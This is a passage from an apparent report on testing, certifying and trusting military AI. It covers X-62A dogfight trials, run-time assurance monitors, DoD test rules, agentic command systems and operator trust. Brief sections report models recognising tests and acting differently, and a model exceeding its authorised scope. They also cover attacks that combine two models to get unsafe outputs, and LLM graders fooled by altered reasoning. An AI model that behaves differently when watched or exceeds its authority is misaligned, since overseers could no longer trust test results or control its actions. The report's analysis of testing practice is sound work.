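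The X-62A first flew against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and then flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Hefron declined to say who won, citing classification. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes an earlier remark by Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall about DARPA's work, that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test".

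This record is weak evidence of reliability. Twenty-one flights without a takeover are compatible with a takeover rate as high as 13% per flight, by the reasoning behind the 3/n bound. The software kept changing, so even that limit doesn't apply to any particular version. The count is also uncertain, because the Pentagon places the 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 21 missions took place before the dogfights started.

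ACE gives better evidence about how to test. Crews put learned software in control of a fighter, found where it behaved differently than in the simulator, and corrected it without losing an aircraft. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Kohler that dogfighting was "the problem to solve so we could start testing" autonomous AI in the air.

Later projects added some of the missing conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in 2025 the X-62A still flew without real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. That year, students at the school tested missile-evading agents in the Have Remy project. According to Aerospace America, engineers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real conditions would fall within the range of variation. The best agents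 advanced through more realistic simulations, and at least five reached the final half dozen live flights, against simulated missiles.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* claims "robust" transfer from simulation to flight over more than 100 test points. Most of the manoeuvres were what the pilots expected, but once the aircraft turned left by banking right and pushing instead of banking left and pulling, and the crew floated out of their seats. The participants judged success by whether the AI agents behaved in flight as they had in simulation, since some missiles were impossible to evade. That is a reasonable way to judge a training method, but a commander would also want to know how often the aircraft survives.

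Testing moved to real sensors in 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights. In earlier tests, people locked onto the targets, but this time the aircraft's AI did so, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Lockheed built the agent whose results it reports, and calculating a success rate from the 27 intercepts requires the number of attempts.

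DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was also flying a modified standard F-16. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then managing the work, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it in the confusion of modern war.

### Limits that act while the system runs

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

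*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce a general design. A main controller, which may be a person or an AI, issues commands. A monitor checks each command against the safety rules and passes it on if it is safe. If it isn't, the monitor changes the command as little as it can or hands control to a simpler backup.

The monitor has to act before the system breaks a rule, because a system can still be obeying the rules when it is already too late to avoid breaking one. Suppose an interceptor at the air base must stay inside the fixed zone and, at its speed of 40 metres a second, needs 50 metres to turn away from the boundary. If it is flying straight at the boundary and is 30 metres away, it is still inside the zone but can no longer avoid leaving. The monitor must therefore order the turn while the interceptor is at least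 50 metres from the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that obey the rules now the "constraint set". The smaller "safe set" contains the states from which the controller can keep obeying them.

This arrangement avoids part of the problem with software updates. The proof covers the monitor and the backup, so engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the main controller, even if that controller is a neural network. The Pentagon described ACE's tests of safety and training rules as work done "in advance of formal verification methods", which prove mathematically that software has a given property.

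The proof still depends on a model of the physical world. In a wind of ten metres a second toward the boundary, the interceptor needs about 70 metres to turn, and a monitor designed for still air will act too late. Engineers can include a range of winds in the model, but the monitor will then intervene more often, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real wind exceeds that range.

Most run-time filters also protect the machine and its surroundings without checking whether an order makes sense. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that earlier work focuses on goals such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A filter at the air base could not distinguish a hobby drone from an armed one of the same model, which is the decision the commander is considering handing over.

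### What the Pentagon's test manual requires

Developers train a model on one set of data and adjust it using another. DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, requires testers to keep a third set that the developers never see. This set must contain realistic scenarios, faulty inputs and kinds of example that were absent from the training data. Otherwise a manufacturer could fit its software to the test data, perhaps without meaning to. For the air-base system, testers might hold back recordings of a fixed-wing drone that the manufacturer has never come across.

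The manual also requires testers to attack the system. They must try to corrupt the data it learns from (data poisoning), deceive it into a wrong output (evasion), and extract information from it by querying it. They also examine the crew, including whether operators can predict what the system will do and notice when it leaves the conditions it can handle.

Testing continues after the system enters service. Program managers must set criteria that trigger new tests, and test organisations must support alerts, automatic disengagement and the ability to revert to an earlier version or a safer mode. At the air base, the safer mode might require operator approval.

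The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The department promised to update the manual once it had mature procedures for testing them. As issued, the manual would cover the air base's classifier if the manufacturer trained it on labelled examples, but not agents like those in ACE or a planning program built on a language model. A force could still follow the manual's approach for the excluded systems, but it would have to work out for itself what an adequate test is.

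### Why a good result may not transfer

Testers can calculate the effect of some changes in surroundings. The classifier in the earlier example gets 99 objects in 100 right on clear days and 80 in 100 in fog. It would therefore make mistakes on about 2% of objects at a base where 5% of them appear in fog, and on 8.6% at a coastal base where 40% do. The first base's overall figure would mislead staff at the second, but each base could work out its own error rate from a test report that gave accuracy by condition.

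That calculation needs a result for every condition that matters, so it can't cover snow if nobody has tested the system in snow. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023 and concluded that even a strong reliability framework can't fully assure how a weapon will perform, because subsystems can interact unpredictably and unexpected situations can arise. Some of the reviewed articles are old for such a fast-moving field, and their remarks on how well AI recognises objects may no longer hold, but even a better classifier would still face conditions that nobody had listed.

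An intelligent opponent is harder to allow for, because he chooses the conditions. Suppose one drone in 10,000 looks like something the classifier ignores. A thousand random trials have about a 90% chance of never including such a drone, so the system would probably pass. But an opponent who discovers this weakness can make every drone he sends look that way, and the classifier would then ignore them all.

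Opposing forces in tests search for such weaknesses, but their failure to find one is limited evidence that none exists. If five people fail to reach the fuel depot in two weeks, a state that captures a copy of the system and studies it for a year might still find a way. A successful attack is more informative because it shows that the weakness is real.

Some systems keep learning after certification. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, contrasts them with static systems, which learn from a fixed set of data before deployment. A certificate describes how a system performed at one time under stated conditions, so it becomes less meaningful as the system changes. An opponent also gains some control over what the system learns. For example, he might fly harmless drones along the same route every evening for a month, until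 the software treats the pattern as clutter, and then send an armed one.

The simplest defence is to freeze the software in the field, retrain it elsewhere and test each new version before release. But this delays updates. If the opponent introduces a new drone and the next version is six weeks away, the operators have to face that drone with the old version until then.

### Eight assumptions that agentic systems break

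In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how much confidence current testing methods could justify in such systems. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents, interviewed a dozen experts and identified eight assumptions behind those practices.

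| Assumption behind established tests | How an agentic system breaks it | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each | It builds its own sequences of actions, and similar-looking actions can differ greatly in effect | Approve it for a narrow mission and examine every step, including those behind a good final answer |
| Testers know the inputs beforehand | It chooses which sources to consult | Record where each input came from |
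| The connected tools and systems stay the same | It can gain tools, data feeds and further agents after certification | Check high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they take effect |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step shapes the next, so one starting point can lead to different plans | Repeat the same task many times to measure normal variation |
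| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory grows and alters its behaviour without an update | Compare it with a frozen copy and give test evidence an expiry date |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation develops | Trace what caused a change and judge whether it was justified |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents pass each other free text, and errors travel with it | Test the assembled system, and again whenever an agent joins |
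| A person can supervise it | It is opaque, fast and changeable, and approvals can become routine | Left to future research |

The first assumption fails in a way that is easy to overlook. Richard and colleagues imagine a program that allocates units across a theatre of war. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins, which would leave the attacking force exposed at its most vulnerable moment. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both moves under "unit reassignment", test one and consider the type covered.

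Memory causes a different kind of failure. A program that tracks ships at sea passes its picture from one watch officer to the next, including earlier inferences that it doesn't mark as such. The new officer can't tell which ships were detected by radar and which were inferred by the program. Because nobody has changed the software, no rule requires a new test. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system, feed it a sample of the same live inputs and measure how far the system in use has diverged from it.

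Results from testing agents separately may also not hold once the agents are combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. The experiment shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe together, but the attacker chose the combination on purpose, so 43% is not an estimate for a military staff system. Similarly, three planning agents might produce supply, strike and reconnaissance plans that are each sound but assume different timetables.

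The remedies replace one broad claim, that the system is safe to use, with ten narrower claims that testers could try to support. One is that testers can tell a real change in behaviour from the system's normal variation. Several of the tools are immature. Examining every step produces more logs than people can read, so developers use a second language model to grade them. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such graders for exploration and sorting, but not for certifying a system.

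The argument has limits, most of which Richard and colleagues acknowledge. They mostly inferred the eight problems from the general properties of agentic systems, without testing a military one, and classified programmes may already have dealt with some of them. Agentic systems also vary, and one with no lasting memory, a fixed list of tools and one narrow job would satisfy several of the old assumptions. A force could choose such a design for that reason, although it would give up some of the flexibility that made agents attractive.

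### Capability, reliability and behaviour under test

Results from commercial AI models show how far apart capability and reliability can be. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In 2026 it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for tasks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time, and about three hours for tasks it completes 80% of the time.

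A military user would usually want a success rate well above 80%. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of a task, 80% success at three hours would correspond to 99% success at about eight minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, and METR's tasks are very different from military planning. But an agent that fails half the time could still complete two days' work in a demonstration for a general.

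Testers must also allow for the possibility that these models behave differently when tested. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models can sometimes recognise a test. A good result may therefore partly reflect behaviour that the model would not show in actual use. The air base's drone classifier cannot recognise a test, so this concern applies much more to agentic systems in headquarters.

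Tests can still find serious faults. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In a military system, the same fault would mean exceeding the limits of its authority, and even a very capable model can have it. Failing such tests is a good reason to withhold authority, though passing them would have been a weaker reason to grant it.

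### Who does the testing

This testing takes people, ranges and time. The Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems. Even so, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that issued the test manual.

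Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports both the proposed cut and a draft law that would give the same office more duties. The office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft in June 2026, when neither the cut nor the new duties were final.

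Faster testing during use may partly make up for less testing beforehand. Lockheed Martin says that its engineers wrote, debugged and tested updates for the X-62A within hours, and Richard and colleagues accept that some evidence about agentic systems can only come from using them in service. New drones may also appear faster than any formal test programme can cover them.

But the X-62A flew with a pilot on board who could switch off the AI, and the missiles it dodged were simulated. Neither protection exists when a weapon operates unsupervised against a real attack. The engineers who made those quick changes also worked for the manufacturer, which has an interest in the result. Testing in use would still need independent people to identify wreckage, label the doubtful cases and keep some data away from the manufacturer. A force that relied on such testing would probably need more of these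 people than it has now, and would need them at every base.

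## How operators' trust changes and how it is measured

The machine and its operator produced the air base's clean record together, and how much she contributed depends on how far she relies on the machine. Her trust in the machine changes as she watches it work, so a commander who measured that trust only at the end of her training would know little about it three years later.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

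Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, watching what they do, or recording signals from their bodies. Scielzo and Lin (2025) used all three methods in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. They put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator, where each directed four drones against enemy air defences. The drones' combined sensors gave every possible target a confidence score, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. In some runs the scores were misleading, so a decoy could look like a real target.

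A tablet in the cockpit took trust ratings from 1 to 5 and blinked if 45 seconds passed without one. Ratings measure an attitude, which only the operator can report. But a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean 80%, so researchers can't compare it directly with the system's accuracy. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) avoided this problem in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* by asking people how likely the AI was to answer correctly next time. Both kinds of question interrupt the work, and an operator may give the answer she thinks her commander wants.

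Behavioural measures of trust include how often people accept a recommendation, override it or look for more information first. In the simulator, participants could open each drone's sensor data to check the combined score. Behaviour matters more for safety than what people say, but it is an ambiguous sign of trust. The operator at the air base may accept a proposal she doubts because she has no time to check it, or because headquarters counts failures to act as mistakes.

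Bodily signals can be recorded continuously without asking operators questions. Scielzo and Lin used a wristband to record pulse and skin conductance, but the simulator's metal shell disrupted the data so badly that they could use only heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats. Heart-rate variability also changes with workload, which the experimenters increased in some runs by making fishing boats turn hostile. Eye movements are easier to interpret because an operator who never looks at the camera picture can't be checking the classifier's label against it. DARPA's dogfighting programme assessed trust using pilots' eye movements and their handling of the AI's controls.

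Scielzo and Lin report that the ratings were an indicator of trust. Others should repeat the study because both researchers work for CAE, a simulator company, and had validated the rating scale themselves in earlier research.

### Comparing reliance with performance

Researchers test whether trust is calibrated by comparing how much people rely on a system with how well it performs. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026), they usually vary an AI tool's trustworthiness and see whether people's reliance changes to match.

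The crudest measure of calibration compares how often an operator accepts the system's proposals with how often the system is right. These rates can nearly match even when the operator judges individual proposals badly. At the air base, the operator accepted 588 of 600 proposals (98%), and the system was right about 591 (98.5%). A second operator could also accept 588 but reject 12 real threats, which would mean she had accepted all nine of the system's wrong proposals.

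| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals accepted | 588 of 591 | 579 of 591 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| All proposals accepted | 98% | 98% |

A useful measurement therefore separates over-reliance (the share of wrong proposals an operator accepts) from under-reliance (the share of correct proposals she rejects). The first operator has 0% over-reliance and 0.5% under-reliance, and the second has 100% and 2%.

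It should also separate operating conditions. The classifier in the earlier example is right 99% of the time on clear days and 80% in fog. An operator who accepts 90% of its proposals in both conditions relies on it nine points too little in clear weather and ten points too much in fog. If half the proposals come in fog, the two gaps almost cancel out in her average.

Wrong proposals are rare, so the base would wait years for enough of them to measure over-reliance well. It could instead plant some, such as a recording of geese labelled as a hostile drone, as long as the software blocks the launch if the operator approves it. If she caught all of 100 planted errors, the upper limit on her miss rate would be about 3% by the 3/n rule, compared with 28% from the nine real ones. Planted errors probably make an operator more alert, so her miss rate without them could be higher.

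### How trust moves after successes and failures

Suppose T is the operator's trust on a scale from 0 to 1, read as her estimate of how often the system is right. A simple model updates it after every result:

after a success, T becomes T + g(1 − T)

after a failure, T becomes T − lT

Each success raises trust by a fraction g of the remaining distance to full trust, and each failure removes a fraction l of existing trust. With g at 0.02 and l at 0.2, an operator whose trust starts at 0.5 reaches 0.67 after 20 successes. One failure lowers her trust to 0.53, and she needs 17 more successes to return to 0.67.

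A failure can lower an operator's trust more than a success raises it, even if she is unbiased. If g and l are both 0.02 and her trust is 0.9, a failure lowers it by 1.8 percentage points and a success raises it by only 0.2, because the failure surprises her more. Her response is biased when l is larger than g.

Its long-run effect follows from setting the average gain equal to the average loss. If the system is right with probability p, trust settles around

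pg ÷ [pg + (1 − p)l]

When g equals l, this is p, so the operator's trust ends up calibrated. When l is ten times g, she stays too distrustful however long she uses the system. Her trust settles at only 0.47 if the system is right 90% of the time, and at 0.87 if it is right 98.5% of the time. But the calculation assumes that she sees the failures. If she never learns about any of them, her trust climbs toward 1 whatever the system's real accuracy, so a clean record based on poor investigation can mislead her as well as the commander.

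In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people differ in this way. Their 51 participants supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across, while also doing subtraction problems. They could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They reported changes in their trust in steps of five percentage points, and the simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without reporting.

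The researchers' model calculates new trust from old trust and recent performance, and can use different coefficients when the robots do better or worse than expected. They fitted it to each person's first session and tested its predictions on the second. About 59% of people fell into a group whose trust faded at similar rates in good and bad spells, 33% into one that was quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and 8% into one with the opposite pattern. (These percentages fit 49 people, not 51.)

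The distrustful group only partly fits its description. Its existing trust did fade faster when performance was poor, but the model's separate coefficient for performance has the wrong sign, so that term raises the group's trust slightly when performance worsens. The study is stronger evidence that operators differ than that a third of them follow the simple model. A model fitted to similar people sometimes predicted the second session better than one fitted to the individual alone, so a force might be able to place a new operator in a group after a short trial and then monitor her with fewer questions.

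Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju compared how people updated their trust in an AI with a Bayesian standard. They recruited 240 American adults online and gave each of them ten items in each of three tasks, for a total of 7,200 decisions. For each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI answer, then saw the correct answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures.

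After the t-th result, a Bayesian's estimate of the AI's accuracy should move by

(f − m) ÷ (n₀ + t)

where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the estimate before the result, and n₀ is the number of past cases that the starting belief is worth. The researchers worked out n₀ by asking people in advance how a right or wrong answer would change their minds. Someone who starts at 90%, with a belief worth 20 cases, should drop 4.3 points if the first answer is wrong. Biswas and colleagues found that people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should, which for this person would be 2.2 points. An operator who updates that slowly would go on trusting the classifier for some time after a software update made it worse.

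People also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next, unrelated task with an estimate three to four points higher. Once the researchers accounted for that earlier estimate, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no further difference. Belief in the AI most strongly influenced whether people handed over a decision, and confidence in their own ability made them less likely to do so. The participants were civilians who learned the correct answer immediately, whereas an operator may never learn it. Still, a staff officer whose language model writes good summaries could easily trust its target proposals more than its record with targets justifies.

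In PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, Joseph Lyons, a US Air Force researcher, says that he and his colleagues found no sign that bad experiences with one drone worsened pilots' views of similar ones. The pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable one, though the unreliable one took more mental effort to deal with. Lyons wants others to replicate the result. Pilots may find it easier to judge several aircraft separately than to judge separately several tasks performed by the same software.

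The amount of trust lost after a failure may also change over time. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* draws on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who compared their role with a developing machine teammate to that of a parent. They might forgive its unethical acts early on, but expected to lose trust in it if it did the same once they considered it mature. In the simple model, a long good record could raise trust and also increase l.

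### Fighter pilots and the collision avoidance system

There is less evidence from real operators. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, called trust within the armed forces "significantly under-researched". One system that researchers have followed into service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona in 2016.

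Niedober (2014) explains how the automatic ground-collision avoidance system decides to take over. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take through a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. If that path is about to touch the ground, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off, so it can protect them only if they trust it enough to leave it on.

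Earlier ground collision systems only gave warnings, which were sometimes false and were no use to a pilot who had passed out. False alarms are more serious when the system takes the controls, because an unwanted pull-up could spoil an attack. According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, the designers therefore ranked their aims. The system must first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then avoid the ground.

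To find out what counted as getting in the way, the team had pilots fly toward terrain under different conditions and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The team measured the limit as time before impact, whereas earlier designers had thought of it as a height above the ground.

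Suppose that pilots consider an automatic pull-up needless if it starts more than 5.5 seconds before impact, and that the aircraft can no longer clear the ground if it starts less than 4 seconds before. The system has 1.5 seconds in which it can act without annoying the pilot or hitting the ground. The designers called this interval the "nuisance budget". (The figures here are illustrative.)

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, as it was designed to prevent up to 98% of historical accidents of this kind, and its familiar pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Two arrows on the display moved toward each other as a take-over approached, so the pilots could see it coming. The study shows what a small group of specialists believed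 had shaped their trust, but it did not measure how much each feature contributed.

The US Air Force put Auto-GCAS into its F-16s in September 2014, and its researchers began following ordinary pilots to study their trust in the system. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the first aircraft the system was credited with saving was an F-16 over Syria. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported, after a year of interviews, that pilots generally trusted the system but kept a healthy scepticism, and that news of lives saved had helped build their trust.

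They also found that the arrows could change how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues had raised the same worry about the test pilots. Pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively, and the arrows show them how close to the ground they can go. The 98% figure was based on the assumption that pilots would fly as they had before.

Too little trust in automation can also cause deaths. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on air accidents, attributes the long delay in fitting Auto-GCAS to distrust. Its other example is the 2015 crash of a Black Hawk helicopter in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed seven Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen. The crew became disoriented in fog at night and set up the automatic hover, but engaged it far too late. The slides attribute this delay to reluctance to use automation, though disorientation alone might explain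 it.

The base commander could use the nuisance budget's method of finding out which proposals operators consider a waste of time and designing around them. If the manufacturer made the classifier ignore anything that might be a bird, operators would see fewer false alarms and trust it more, but the classifier would probably miss more armed drones. The designers of Auto-GCAS openly accepted a similar loss when they ranked avoiding the ground third among their priorities. Their system also had an easier task, since a mountain is always something to avoid and isn't disguised.

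An operator's trust in a system can stay the same while the level of trust she requires before relying on it changes. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights from 2021 to 2023 and treated trust and this threshold as separate and both changing over time. An operator might accept a proposal over an empty field and reject an identical one over a public road, even though she trusts the classifier equally in both cases.

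### What officers say they would trust

Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and described the results for the Modern War Institute. These colleges train many of the future generals and admirals who will decide what to adopt. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enhanced technology in a war against a major power, and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine attributes across the descriptions, including how precise the technology was, whether it killed, who supervised it and how many civilians died.

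Nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings. They trusted the technology more when it was precise, non-lethal and supervised by humans, and when it protected both civilians and their own troops. Compliance with international law also raised trust, even when the officers read that China or Russia was adopting similar technology. Trust fell sharply for machines that carried out lethal strikes by themselves.

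One officer wanted precision above 95% before trusting a strike system with no human to hold accountable. The air-base classifier would meet that threshold, with 98.5% of its proposals correct, but would still make 30 wrong engagements a year if it acted on its own. A threshold that sounds strict in a survey can allow many errors when the system is used often.

A month later Lushenko ran the same experiment with nearly 500 officer cadets across the United States. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and tolerated more misidentified targets, particularly when the technology contributed most to the mission. Neither group is a representative sample, and the senior officers' 800 ratings come from fewer than 100 people. Both groups were also judging hypothetical systems, and officers who distrust a weapon in a survey might rely on it heavily when twenty drones are approaching.

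The public's answers to survey questions about lethal autonomous weapons depend on the wording. Krause's review found considerable opposition in Britain and the United States, but much less when pollsters described a context for the weapons' use and did not frame it as a matter of life and death. An armed force could therefore probably get a favourable survey result by choosing the wording.

### Automation bias and experience with AI

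Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, or without checking it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

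People with the least experience with AI were slightly more likely to avoid its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also mattered.

This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more likely to over-rely on a system. Consistent with this, Biswas and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI began with higher estimates of its accuracy. But Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned the advice, not participants' knowledge of AI, so people who knew more may also differ in other ways. Their participants were also members of the public with no training on the system. A force could test this directly by planting errors before and after a course.

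### Why a good record weakens supervision

Complacency is when operators monitor a system less because it seems to be working well. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation, forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for engine faults. They also had to notice any fault the system missed.

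The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant groups were much worse at catching its failures. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whatever the reliability. Steady automation seems to lead people to shift their attention to other work, which is sensible when attention is limited, until the automation fails.

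The effect can outweigh an improvement in the machine. Suppose the air-base classifier makes 30 wrong proposals a year and the operator catches 90% of them, so three get through. An update cuts the wrong proposals to ten, but after a quiet year the operator catches only half of them, so five get through.

Her clean record therefore helps to weaken the supervision that produced it. If she has stopped catching errors, the base would lose less by removing her than the old logs suggest, but that doesn't show whether the machine's own error rate is acceptable. The base could also restore her attention. Giving her fewer other tasks would help, judging by the 1993 experiment, and planted errors might too, because they make the system's reliability appear to vary. Removing other tasks is harder in a combat aircraft, where the purpose of the automation is to free the pilot for them. *Calibrating Pilot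 Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) treats the problem as how to divide attention well between the autopilot and everything else.

### High trust and the case for delegation

A commander can use trust measurements to identify operators who accept wrong proposals, reject good ones, or fail to adjust when fog comes in. Each problem has a remedy, such as training, a better display or more time for each decision. Extending a machine's authority because operators trust it highly is much harder to justify.

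People tend to trust machines that work, so high trust is some evidence that a machine performs well. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, cites a correlation of 0.60 between a robot's performance and people's trust in it, from a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. Kalluri gives two different sample sizes for the meta-analysis, but if the correlation is right, performance accounts for about 36% of the variation in trust. Other factors, including the operator's character, account for the rest. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation raised people's first estimate of the AI's accuracy, made before they had seen it do anything, by about eight percentage points.

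Trust and performance can move in opposite directions. In Kalluri's simulated teams, trust was highest (73 out of 100) with an unreliable robot that completed only a third of its tasks, and lowest (38) in the most productive team. The simulation had no human participants and its results depend on the rules Kalluri chose, so it shows only that such a mismatch is possible.

Even well-informed trust would add little to the air base's case for delegating. The operator trusts the classifier because she watched the same 588 clean engagements already recorded in the log, so a commander who treats the log and her trust as separate reasons to delegate counts those engagements twice. Low trust can be more useful, because she may have noticed a problem that isn't in the log, such as a label that flickers whenever two drones cross. Her low trust could also be prejudice, but somebody can check whether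 the problem is real.

In a headquarters, it may be impossible to tell whether trust in an AI system is calibrated. Benk and Sokol point out that measuring calibration requires a correct answer and a stable standard to judge it by. The air base has both, since an object either was a hostile drone or wasn't. A plan for moving three brigades has no such answer, because nobody can observe how the rejected plans would have gone. The standard may not be stable either, because the software may change what the commander wants while she is using it. Staff can still check the plan's facts, such as whether the bridges on its route would carry the tanks, but those checks can't show whether they trust the planning system as a whole too much.

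## What happened when armed forces gave machines more authority

Experiments can show how people come to rely on a machine, and armed forces have acted on that reliance in war. Learning from those cases requires knowing what evidence the force had beforehand, what authority it gave the machine and what happened next. How much a case can show depends on who reported it and what they could check.

### Short warning times in air defence

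Armies and navies accepted automatic modes early in air defence because attackers could arrive faster than a crew could respond. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces US interest in automation to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and, later, the fear of atomic bombers. By the late 1950s, a network called SAGE was turning radar reports into tracks and showing operators which defences were in range. In the 1980s, the US Army introduced the Patriot missile system and the Navy introduced Aegis, which connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Both have an automatic mode for raids that would overwhelm human operators.

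If a ship's radar picks up missiles 20 kilometres away, flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second, they will arrive in 67 seconds. A crew that needs 15 seconds for each decision can deal with only four of them. A close-range gun such as the Phalanx might be able to hit them only in the last 1,500 metres, which they cover in five seconds.

So navies accepted automation largely because they could lose a ship by waiting, and less because anyone had proved how rarely the software made mistakes. The setting also helped, because few harmless objects fly low and fast toward a warship, and the Phalanx's speed and angle limits can exclude some of those.

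CNAS says that weapons with autonomous functions have proved "effective, reliable, and safe in combat" over eight decades. Most of its examples are homing torpedoes, missiles and bombs whose target a person had already chosen. They provide little evidence about weapons that choose their own targets, which CNAS considers riskier. One such weapon, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could search an area for ships, left service without being used in combat.

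### The airliner and the Aegis cruiser

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how Aegis tracked and classified aircraft and matched weapons to targets, while people decided whether to fire. They had about four minutes to decide after the airliner appeared on radar.

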